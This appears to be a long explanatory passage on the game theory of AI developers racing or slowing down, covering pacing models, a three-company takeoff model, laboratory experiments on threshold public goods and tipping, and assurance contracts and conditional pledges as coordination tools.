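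Suppose the hazard is 0.10 and Alder is at the threshold, half a year of full-speed work ahead of Birch. If Alder slows to half speed, Birch needs a year to catch up. Alder then paces if Birch does and goes back to racing if Birch keeps racing. The table shows what each choice is worth to Alder, as a multiple of its current annual profit.

| | Birch would pace once level | Birch would keep racing |
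|---|---|---|
| Alder slows down now | 4.57 | 3.83 |
| Alder keeps racing | 4.00 | 4.00 |

This is an assurance game. Alder should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 23% chance that Birch will slow down after catching up. Birch would want to slow down at that point if Alder did, since slowing down is worth 5 and racing 4. A believable pledge from Birch could therefore be enough to make Alder slow down, although Birch would not slow down until a year later.

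The leader has to move first and give up its whole lead, which may be hard to accept. In the paper's example, the leader loses little by slowing if its rival never slows. It gets 0.3396 from slowing until the rival catches up, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout. Roussel and colleagues find a worse possibility in their model of two states. If the leader fears losing control of its AI and the laggard does not fear this enough, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

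Threatening to race does not make pacing possible at lower hazards. Suppose both companies pace until one speeds up, and then both race forever. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing only when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, and that condition already applied without the threat.

The companies can also agree too late. If they are level with each other but already above the threshold, they have to stop completely until the threshold catches up, and the hazard continues in the meantime. With the numbers above, stopping is better than racing only if they are less than about 11 months of full-speed work past the threshold. At 11 months, the pause would take nearly 22 months. If they are further past it, both prefer to keep racing, although they would have paced if they had agreed to earlier.

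If both companies give enough weight to future profits, they can each earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. Taking turns exposes everyone else to the hazard, so an agreement that companies willingly keep may still be unsafe.

### Hidden capabilities

The example so far has assumed that Alder and Birch can see each other's capabilities immediately. Real companies build and use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. During the lag, the model earns nothing and creates no hazard, and rivals cannot see it. A company that secretly starts racing builds up a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react, and keeps that lead afterwards.

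In the example with a hazard of 0.10, breaking away is worth 4 if the rival notices at once, and its value rises toward 6.7 as the lag grows. At a lag of 3.1 years, it passes 5, the value of pacing. With a hazard of 0.06, breaking away becomes worth more than pacing after a lag of only about six months, and at 0.05 any lag is enough. These figures depend on the invented growth rates, but they show that secrecy matters most when companies only slightly prefer pacing to racing.

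If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can continue however long the lag is. But under the looser definition of equilibrium used here, mutual racing is then an equilibrium too, however high the hazard. The paper suggests that companies could shorten the lag by letting outsiders track their unreleased models, for example by having an evaluator from METR, an organization that tests AI models, work inside the company.

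An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies companies that can stop but never restart. The race always ends if each company sees immediately when the other stops and the hazard eventually outweighs the profit from going further. At some point, a company would not want to continue even if its rival had stopped. If Alder stops there, Birch sees this and stops too, so Alder does not need to trust Birch. The argument also works with more than two companies.

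If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first company to stop falls behind while its rival continues to endanger both. If the average delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational companies almost always stop. Faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because each company then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster detection makes stopping an equilibrium again.

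Armstrong and his co-authors found that information was dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can use information only to judge how close a rival is. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company can also use information to respond to what its rival does, and restraint is possible because the rival expects that response.

### Three companies that choose their speed once

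Gan, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. The paper models three companies during a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable and keeps it fixed throughout the period. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

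A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the future value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each company has some value at the end, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving earlier raises a company's chance of winning the prize. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

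| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Companies choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the research share that would be best for the three companies together if they all had to use the same one. It leaves out the interests of customers and the public. Under this rule, companies spend almost nothing on capability research but still finish, because the computing power they own doubles every six months.

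To see why the three developers race, let V be the reduction in total hazard over the takeoff period if they all took one more month. Each month of delay costs them 0.25% of the value of their future profits, because the profits arrive later. Under a common rule, they should therefore keep slowing down until V falls to 0.25%.

A company that slows down alone gains less and loses more than it would if all three slowed together. Its extra month reduces the total hazard by only V/3, because the other two companies are as dangerous as before. It loses the same 0.25% from the delay and about another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only if V/3 is above 2.75%, which means V must be above about 8.3%. With N companies, V must exceed Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning,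 and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

The race thus has two causes: each company wants the prize, and each counts only part of the benefit of slowing down. If the contest for the prize is removed first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If each company first has to count the full benefit of its own slowing, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest accounts for the remaining 39% of the reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%, but no single figure is correct because each cause makes the other worse.

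A voluntary speed pledge fails in this model even if everyone signs it. Suppose all three companies follow the common rule, so that V is 0.25%. If one of them arrives a month early, it raises the total hazard by about 0.08% and gains about 2.75% from earlier profits and better odds. The other two have the same incentive, so no critical mass of signatories would make the pledge hold.

Setting an example does not help much either. If one company adopts the common rule's 0.06% on its own, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound everyone. A smaller act of restraint might even make rivals speed up. Near the racing equilibrium, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each company has without it, where N is the number of companies. This is always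 true for two companies, but the prize must be more than 3 times that value for three companies and more than 8 times for four.

A pledge to spend more on safety would help, but the companies would offset part of the benefit. If every company spent 25% of its computing power on safety, racing companies would put all the remaining 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Gan applies this result to the safety audits in September's White House accord.

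Besides a binding rule on research shares, Gan finds one other arrangement that produces the slow pace, in which every company immediately publishes all its capability findings. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would make all of them more dangerous, so each would take the full hazard into account. But real companies would be tempted to delay publication or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

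### What Gan assumed

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. The 69 months and the 6% are results that depend on these inputs and on several others he assumed, including a discount rate of 3% a year and a prize worth half the industry's value.

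The danger is probably the most important input. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. The contest then explains 44% of the reduction on average, instead of 65%. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is below about 12%, the companies' impatience and their neglect of the shared hazard are enough to make them spend more than 50% on research, even with no contest. Companies still race at these lower levels of danger, but there is less risk for an agreement to prevent.

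### Why the two models disagree

Fudenberg and Koh find that companies may be able to keep an agreement to pace, while Gan finds that they would break an agreement on speed. The findings differ mainly because rivals can respond to a breach only in Fudenberg and Koh's model. There, Alder and Birch can respond to each other at any moment, so a company considering a breach has to compare pacing with a mutual race. Gan's companies choose their speed once, so a company that goes faster than it promised faces rivals that stay slow for the whole takeoff period.

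A long enough delay in detecting a breach makes the first model behave like the second. In the example above, if Birch could never detect that Alder had started racing, breaking away would be worth 6.7 to Alder and pacing only 5, so the agreement would fail. Gan acknowledges that strategies that respond to visible leads could change the results, and a separate paper takes up how quickly companies would have to detect a breach.

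The number of companies seems to matter less. With two companies instead of three, Gan's model still produces a race, which takes about 28 months and has a 53% chance of catastrophe. More companies could make pacing harder, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on the most capable company. A third company that always raced would eventually take the lead, and Alder and Birch could then no longer avoid the danger by pacing.

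The rewards differ as well. Alder and Birch earn profits indefinitely, so either can always respond to a breach later. Gan's race ends, so a company that cheats shortly before then may have won the prize before anyone responds. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* raises the same question and notes that AI development may turn out to be a race to stay ahead, with no endpoint.

### Measurements that would help

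The most useful measurement may be how long rivals take to notice that a company has sped up, compared with how long the resulting lead lasts. If rivals notice within weeks and can catch up within months, the race is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. It is closer to Gan's if a secret training run can determine which company leads the industry.

Researchers would also need to know whether companies adjust to one another. Records of how each company divides its computing power would show whether it changes course after a rival speeds up or slows down, or keeps to its earlier plans. The closest evidence so far comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which 338 participants played a game in pairs, choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, but participants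 were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. This suggests that competitors do adjust their speed to their rivals, although the researchers had not planned this part of the analysis, and a company with billions of dollars at stake may behave differently.

The value of a head start is easier to study. Gan assumes that being a year ahead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Researchers could use past releases to measure how many customers a company wins by being first with a new capability, and how many of them leave when a rival catches up. If most of them leave, a head start is worth less than Gan assumes and companies have less reason to race.

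Both models also depend on how much safety researchers can learn during a delay. If they learned nothing, the companies in Gan's model would not slow down even under a common rule, because a longer takeoff would only expose them to danger for longer. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, if the threshold hardly moved, the lowest hazard at which pacing can hold would rise from 0.05 to almost 0.10. Neither paper estimates the rate of learning from data.

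## Do people cooperate when a public good needs a minimum number of contributors?

The models of the AI race assume that each company makes the choice that is best for it. Laboratory experiments show how often people reach the better outcome when they play similar games for real money. Many of these experiments use a threshold public good, which everyone receives if contributions reach a set minimum and nobody receives otherwise. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, worked out the theory for people who each contribute either a fixed amount or nothing.

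Suppose five AI companies want a shared laboratory for testing dangerous models and can build it only if at least three of them pay. Paying costs a company 3. The laboratory is worth 10 to every company, including those that don't pay.

| Other companies that pay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from not paying | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Payoff from paying | −3 | −3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
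| Gain from paying | −3 | −3 | 7 | −3 | −3 |

A company gains by paying only when exactly two others pay, because only then does its payment determine whether the laboratory exists. Nobody paying is an equilibrium, and so is exactly three companies paying. If four paid, any one of them could drop out, save 3 and still use the laboratory. If only two paid, any other company could gain 7 by becoming the third.

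In a tipping game, such as the one in which Alder and its four rivals agreed to slow down, each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. An agreement to fund the laboratory stops growing once three companies have joined. It works even if the other two never join, but the companies have to settle which three pay. Those three end up with 7 each and the other two with 10, so every company would rather be one of the two. A company that convinces the others early on that it will never pay can leave them to fund the laboratory.

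If the companies cannot settle this, each may be unsure what the others will do. Suppose that each pays with probability p, independently of the rest. A company is indifferent between paying and not paying when 10 times the chance that exactly two of the other four pay equals the cost of 3:

10 × 6p²(1 − p)² = 3

This holds when p is about 34% or 66%, and both are equilibria. The companies build the laboratory 78% of the time at 66%, but only 22% of the time at 34%. In both equilibria, companies sometimes pay when too few others do to build the laboratory, or when three others have already paid. Their average payoff is 5.9 in the better equilibrium, compared with 8.2 when exactly three companies pay.

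Palfrey and Rosenthal found that such mixed equilibria disappear as the group grows. In this example, if three contributors are still enough, they disappear once there are twelve companies, because no value of p gives a company a 30% chance of being the deciding contributor. The equilibrium with exactly the required number of contributors survives, whether or not contributors get their money back when too few people pay.

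### When one person can hold everyone back

Some public goods require everyone to contribute. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) studied a game in which the least cooperative member of a group limits what everyone earns. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. Students at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort.

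Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose an effort of 7, and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and all the students were best off when everyone chose 7. Yet by the tenth round, 72% of them were choosing 1, the lowest effort.

The researchers then removed the cost of effort. 84% of the students immediately chose 7, and 96% did by the fifth round. When effort became costly again, 84% had dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds. The students evidently understood the game, but succeeding when effort was free did not give them enough confidence to keep choosing 7 once it was costly.

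Pairs did far better with the same payoffs. Among students who kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, effort showed no clear trend.

Simple arithmetic suggests why group size matters so much. If a student expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, the student needs to be more than 50% sure that the partner will choose 7. In a group of 15, if the others choose independently, the student needs to be about 95% sure of each of them. For five companies, the figure would be about 84%. AI developers are few and deal with each other repeatedly, so they are more like the fixed pairs than the large groups.

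The same researchers ran another version in which a student's pay depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest, usually in groups of nine. One cautious student could no longer hold down everyone's pay, and effort did not fall to the lowest level. Nearly all the groups settled at their first-round median. An AI agreement that could still work with one or two holdouts might behave similarly, in which case weak initial terms could be hard to improve later.

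### How likely does the disaster have to be?

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into the group's common account. If the account reached €120, or €20 per student, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, all six lost that money with a probability they knew from the start. Ten groups played at each of three probabilities.

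| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Average kept by a student who pays nothing, if the group falls short | Kept by a student who pays €20, if the group succeeds | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of loss was 10%, students were better off keeping their money and accepting that risk. At 90%, success was worth five times as much as giving up, but only half the groups reached the target, although the rest came close. AI developers who put the risk of catastrophe at a few percent would face the same incentive as the students at 10% (the bottom row), unless restraint cost them much less than half of what they have.

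*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes an experiment with a game of this type, in which groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Genuine free riders did not respond to these messages, but the more cooperative players became more willing to keep contributing after the group had fallen behind.

Chief executives also act on behalf of others, who can replace them. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), players elected representatives to decide for them and could vote them out. Groups tended to elect people who contributed less than their share and left fairer players to make up most of the shortfall. A company's board might likewise favor a chief executive who leaves rivals to make most of the sacrifices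 that caution requires, even if the board wants the whole industry to be careful.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The students in that experiment knew they needed exactly €120. Nobody knows how much caution would prevent an AI catastrophe, or how much damage one would do. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that people cooperated about as well when they were unsure how much they would lose, but that cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was.

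If the threshold is known and a player's contribution is needed to reach it, the contribution prevents the whole loss, even if the size of that loss is uncertain. But if the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, a single contribution only slightly lowers the chance of disaster.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, measured how much uncertainty about a threshold people could tolerate. Each of the ten players in a group could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten of which cost 10 cents each and ten €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each player 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15. The threshold averaged 150 chips, and the group had only 100 of the 10-cent chips.

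If a group's total is already inside the range of possible thresholds, a player who buys one more €1 chip pays 95 cents after the 5-cent return. If the range is w chips wide and every value in it is equally likely, the chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/w, which is worth €15/w to the buyer. Buying it is worthwhile only if w is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8, in which case the players are in an assurance game. With a wider range, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better to hold back even though the group as a whole would gain from removing all the risk.

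Before contributing, players made pledges that did not bind them. Ten groups played with each range.

| Range of possible thresholds | Value to the buyer of a lower chance of disaster, per chip | What the ten groups achieved | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Depends on whether the chip is needed | Eight avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | Four removed all the risk, and six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster | 80% |
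| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None avoided disaster | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None avoided disaster | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | One cut the risk by 7% | 18% |

Cooperation broke down almost exactly where the theory predicted. Narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 didn't help anyone, but narrowing it further to 10 completely changed the outcome. Better forecasts of AI danger might therefore not visibly change companies' behavior until the forecasts are quite precise.

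The players' reasons for pledging also changed. In a questionnaire, those inside the line mostly said they pledged to signal what they intended to contribute, while those outside it mostly said they pledged to get others to contribute. Anyone looking only at the pledges could easily have missed this difference, because average pledges remained well above what players later gave.

Earlier research cited in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* found that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face no threshold.

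AI developers have no agreed danger threshold. Karnofsky's tripwires are an attempt to set one, but developers cannot test conclusively whether a model has reached them. Developers also disagree about the odds, whereas all the players in the experiment knew the same range. However, the line of 15.8 chips depended on a loss of €15. With €100 at stake for each player, the line would have been about 105 chips, and even the widest range would have fallen inside it. A catastrophe that would destroy a company might therefore make restraint worthwhile despite great uncertainty. But slowing down may cost a company billions of dollars, and the line falls as that cost rises. The potential loss matters only relative to this cost, and only as far as the company counts the loss as its own.

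### When players can choose the game

The negotiators of an agreement can partly choose which game its members play. They might directly limit a harmful activity, in which case each member would gain by breaking the limit. Or they might write a less ambitious rule that members want to follow once enough others do. In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2015) gave groups of five German students a similar choice. The students voted on which of two games to play, played the winning game for five rounds, and then voted again, for a total of four votes and 20 rounds. Everyone could see how the others had voted and what each had contributed.

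The table gives a player's earnings per round in tokens worth 10 cents.

| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A: not contributing | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Game A: contributing | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Game B: not contributing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Game B: contributing | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Game A is a prisoner's dilemma in which a player always earns 3 more by not contributing. Game B is a tipping game in which the gain from contributing is −5, −3, −1, 1 or 3 when zero, one, two, three or four others contribute. These are the same gains as for Alder and its four equal rivals. Full cooperation earns each player 10 in game A but 8 in game B, so a group that chooses B gives up the chance to earn 10 each.

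Other groups had a more generous game B, in which contributing earned 2 more tokens and full cooperation was worth 10 in both games. Of these 20 groups, 11 chose B at the first vote and the other nine switched at the second. From then on, all of them contributed fully.

When game B could pay only 8, all 20 groups started with A. In the first round, 62% of players contributed, but in the last round only 5% of players in groups still playing A did. Even so, ten groups never tried B, and only nine were playing it after the final vote. In that last phase, groups in B averaged 7.5 tokens a round, while groups in A averaged 5.5, barely more than they would have earned if nobody had contributed.

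Partial success kept groups in game A, the worse game, and the more a group had contributed there, the less likely it was to leave. Among players whose groups had never tried B, 82% said they would recommend A to newcomers, and one wished the newcomers more cooperative partners. These players blamed their group members for a failure that the game's incentives made likely.

The groups that switched might have contained more cooperative people. To check, Barrett and Dannenberg looked at players who kept voting for A but had to play B because the majority wanted it. Three-quarters of them earned more after the switch.

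The public votes probably also helped. A player who votes for B presumably plans to contribute, and three such players are enough to make contributing worthwhile for the other two. Every group that voted for the less generous game B was contributing fully by the end of the five rounds. In a separate treatment, 20 groups had to play each game once before voting. Without votes to reveal anyone's intentions, five of these groups failed to coordinate in game B and never chose it afterwards.

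The other 15 groups succeeded without a vote, even though the theory of global games predicted that everyone would refuse at these payoffs, at least if players chose once and had slightly inaccurate information. The students knew the payoffs exactly, played together for several rounds and could watch one another, so their success does not refute the theory. But it suggests that players who can watch one another can overcome a good deal of mistrust when there are only five of them.

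Barrett and Dannenberg see the same reluctance in the history of oil pollution at sea. For more than 50 years, governments tried to limit what tankers discharged. In the 1970s they switched to a standard for how tankers are built, which cost more but was easier to enforce, because ports could turn away ships that did not meet it.

A limit on the speed of AI development may be like game A. A common standard for security or testing may be more like game B, since customers could come to expect it from every developer. The experiment suggests that negotiators could spend too long on the limit, particularly if companies partly comply with it. But game B offered the students 80% of the best possible result, and a testing standard that left most of the danger in place would be a much worse substitute for slowing down.

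### Why 25% is not a rule for companies

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested how large a committed minority must be to change a group's social convention. They let online groups settle on an arbitrary convention that members followed only because others did, then added a minority that always pushed an alternative. The old convention survived when the minority was smaller than about a quarter of the group, but the whole group quickly switched when it was larger. Standard economic theory would have required a majority of 51% for the switch, according to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*.

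*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) tested a threshold model like Granovetter's on groups whose preferences gradually moved away from an existing norm. Members weighed the benefit of abandoning the norm against the penalty for being different. The model correctly predicted whether the norm would tip in 96% of the groups. When members could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. The people who started a change tended to tolerate risk more and dislike conformity more than the others.

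This work's method of comparing gains and losses applies to AI developers, but the 25% threshold does not, because it depends on the conditions in Centola's groups. Their members had no stake in which convention won, so they lost nothing by switching once others had switched. The committed minority also had no business to lose while it waited for the others to follow. A developer that slows down, however, may lose customers for as long as any major rival does not. The model in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) shows that even for environmental norms, the same intervention can tip a population, do little or provoke a backlash, depending on people's preferences and how burdensome the new behavior is for them.

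The share also depends on the number of members and who they are. In the invented industries described earlier, the share of companies that had to bind themselves before the rest would follow was 20% when one leader was enough, 60% for five equal companies and 90% for 20. In a group of five, one company's decision can change the share by 20 percentage points, so a percentage is of little use without the companies' names.

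Because there are only a handful of developers, a negotiator can ask each one which rivals would have to slow down before it would. The answers would be more useful than any general percentage, although a company that benefits from its rivals' caution has a reason to seem easier to persuade than it is.

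## How does a pledge that depends on other pledges work?

If each developer told a negotiator which rivals would have to slow down before it did, those answers could become pledges. Each developer would promise to slow down if enough others promised too, and someone would then work out which promises took effect.

In the simplest version, every company's pledge has the same condition. This works like an assurance contract, which binds those who sign it only if enough people sign, and otherwise returns whatever they paid. Crowdfunding sites use such contracts, and treaties that take effect only once they have a minimum number of members work on a similar principle.

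In the testing laboratory example, five companies can build the laboratory if three of them pay 3 each, and it is worth 10 to each of the five. The table shows what a company gains by signing up to pay under each of three rules.

| Other companies that sign | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three must sign, no refund | −3 | −3 | 7 | −3 | −3 |
| Three must sign, refund if too few do | 0 | 0 | 7 | −3 | −3 |
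| All five must sign, refund if any refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

With a refund, no company risks paying for a laboratory that never opens. Free riding is still a problem in the second row, because a company that expects three others to sign saves 3 by staying out. In the third row no company can free ride, because one that refuses also loses the laboratory. Signing is then weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better.

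But the third rule also gives each company a veto. If Elm refuses, perhaps to get better terms, the others get nothing. A company that expects Elm to refuse has no reason to sign either. This rule has 27 equilibria, and the companies build the laboratory in only one of them.

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) illustrates the same weakness with a town that needs a dike. If all 25 residents have to agree to help, there are more than 33 million equilibria, and the dike gets built in only one of them. If agreeing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, the only two equilibria are that everyone agrees or that nobody does.

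In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) describe a system in which people choose how much to pay. Neighbors who want a streetlight each offer any sum, and a collector buys the light if the offers cover its cost and returns the money if they don't. Suppose the light costs $100 and is worth $60 to each of two neighbors. If both offer $50, neither can offer less without losing the light.

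If both offer nothing, neither gains by offering more, because neither would pay $100 alone. Bagnoli and Lipman rule out this second equilibrium by assuming that nobody makes a plainly foolish offer and that everyone allows for small mistakes by others. A neighbor then has some chance of getting the light by offering $50, but none by offering nothing. Under these assumptions, people always buy the light when it is worth more to them than it costs.

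The result also requires everyone to know what the light is worth to everyone else, and it is harder to achieve when the amount of the good can vary. If paying a dollar less reduces the lighting by only a dollar's worth, and all the neighbors share that loss, each has a reason to pay less. A slowdown in AI development can also vary in amount, so companies might each do slightly less than their share. An agreement could discourage this by lapsing if any member fell short, but that would give each member a veto again.

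### Paying people when the deal fails

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, which pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people sign. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a project that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. An entrepreneur offers to carry it out if all ten pay $80 each. If anyone refuses, those who signed pay nothing and get $5 each.

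| Other people who sign | 0 to 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from refusing | $0 | $0 |
| Payoff from signing | $5 | $20 |

Signing is now better whatever the others do, so even a person who expects the project to fail has a reason to sign. If only nine people signed, the entrepreneur would owe them $45 in bonuses. But if everyone reasons this way, all ten sign and the entrepreneur owes nothing. Tabarrok compares this to a guarantee on bank deposits, which can prevent a bank run and so never has to pay out. The entrepreneur could also charge $90 instead of $80 and keep $100 as profit.

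An entrepreneur who misjudges how much people value a project can lose money. If the project were worth only $70 to each person, nine people could sign for the bonus while the tenth refused, and the entrepreneur would owe $45. Tabarrok also considers the case where people keep their valuations private. If the valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the most profitable contract for a large group succeeds only about half the time. If they cluster closely around the average, it can succeed more than 99% of the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that the contracts will rarely raise much money, because it is usually hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum.

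When only some people have to sign, the bonus still rules out the equilibrium in which nobody signs, but free riding returns. In the laboratory example with three required signatures, exactly three companies sign and the other two use the laboratory for free. If they can't settle which three and each signs with the same probability, they build the laboratory 83% of the time with a refund alone and 85% with a bonus of 3. The main benefit of the bonus is therefore that the companies can't get stuck with no signatures.

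An experiment on property sales tested a rule of this kind. A buyer needed several owners to sell, and those who held out could earn more if enough others sold. In the second half of the sessions, groups reached the required number of sellers nearly twice as often when sellers were promised a bonus if the deal failed, according to *Breaking Ground* (2026), a Marginal Revolution post by one of the experimenters.

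A government or foundation could offer AI developers a bonus for signing. If the agreement required every developer to sign and all of them wanted it, even a small bonus might be enough to get them to sign. But a developer that disliked the agreement might sign for the money while counting on a rival to refuse, so that the agreement never took effect. If the agreement required only some developers, each would also compare the bonus with what it could earn, perhaps billions of dollars, by staying out and racing while the others slowed down.

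### Working out which pledges take effect

Developers will probably set different conditions. Suppose Alder and Birch will each slow down if at least two others do, Cedar and Dogwood each require three others, and Elm requires five. Elm has only four rivals, so its pledge amounts to a refusal.

You can find out which pledges take effect by first assuming that all of them do. You then strike out every pledge whose condition fails, count those that remain, and repeat until no more fail.

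| Round | Pledges remaining | Others each can count on | Struck out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | 4 | Elm, which requires 5 |
| 2 | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood | 3 | None |

Four companies slow down. Now suppose that Dogwood requires four others instead of three.

| Round | Pledges remaining | Others each can count on | Struck out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | 4 | Elm, which requires 5 |
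| 2 | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood | 3 | Dogwood, which requires 4 |
| 3 | Alder, Birch, Cedar | 2 | Cedar, which requires 3 |
| 4 | Alder, Birch | 1 | Alder and Birch, which require 2 |

No company slows down, although only one of them asked for slightly more.

This procedure always finds the largest group whose conditions can all hold together. Its members meet one another's conditions in every round, so none is ever struck out. It also works if companies name particular rivals or give the leaders more weight, as long as an extra participant never makes anyone's condition harder to meet.

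If the companies instead waited to see who had already slowed down, like the crowd in Granovetter's model, none would slow down in either example, because every company requires at least two others to do so. With conditional pledges, four companies in the first example slow down that would otherwise have waited for one another forever.

### What happens when people use conditional pledges

Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, turned this procedure into a method for funding public goods. "Binary" means that each person contributes either a fixed amount or nothing. Each person states the minimum number of contributors they require before contributing, and the largest group whose conditions all hold then contributes.

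*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015), an earlier account of the experiment, describes its design. Players were in groups of five, and in each of 20 rounds every player had 10 points to either keep or invest in full. Each investment gave 6 points to every player, including the investor. A player therefore lost 4 points by investing, but if all five invested, each got 30 points, compared with 10 if nobody did. In some groups, players could only choose whether to invest. In others, each player could refuse or agree to invest if at least a chosen number of others did, from zero to four. A computer carried out the pledges.

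| Share who invested in the last ten rounds | Yes or no | Conditional pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits, and all know it | 60% | 93% |
| Some may not benefit, and players know only their own case | 53% | 81% |

The second row counts only players who benefited from the investments. Investment declined over time in the groups without conditional pledges, as it usually does in such experiments.

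Conditional pledges worked because players could offer more without risking much. Suppose three players invest on the condition that two others do, and the remaining two refuse. The investors get 18 points each and the refusers get 28. If one refuser offers to invest on the condition that all four others do, nothing changes. If the second makes the same offer, all five invest and get 30 each. Neither could have lost by offering. Reischmann and Oechssler call such offers unexploitable, and they prove that if players keep making them, groups can settle only on outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing.

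When all five players benefit, those outcomes have either four or five investors. If four players each agree to invest only if three others do, they each get 24, while the fifth refuses and gets 34. The four could put pressure on the fifth by each requiring all four others to invest, since a refusal would then leave everyone with 10. A stricter condition can persuade a free rider to invest, but it also allows one player's refusal to stop everyone else from investing.

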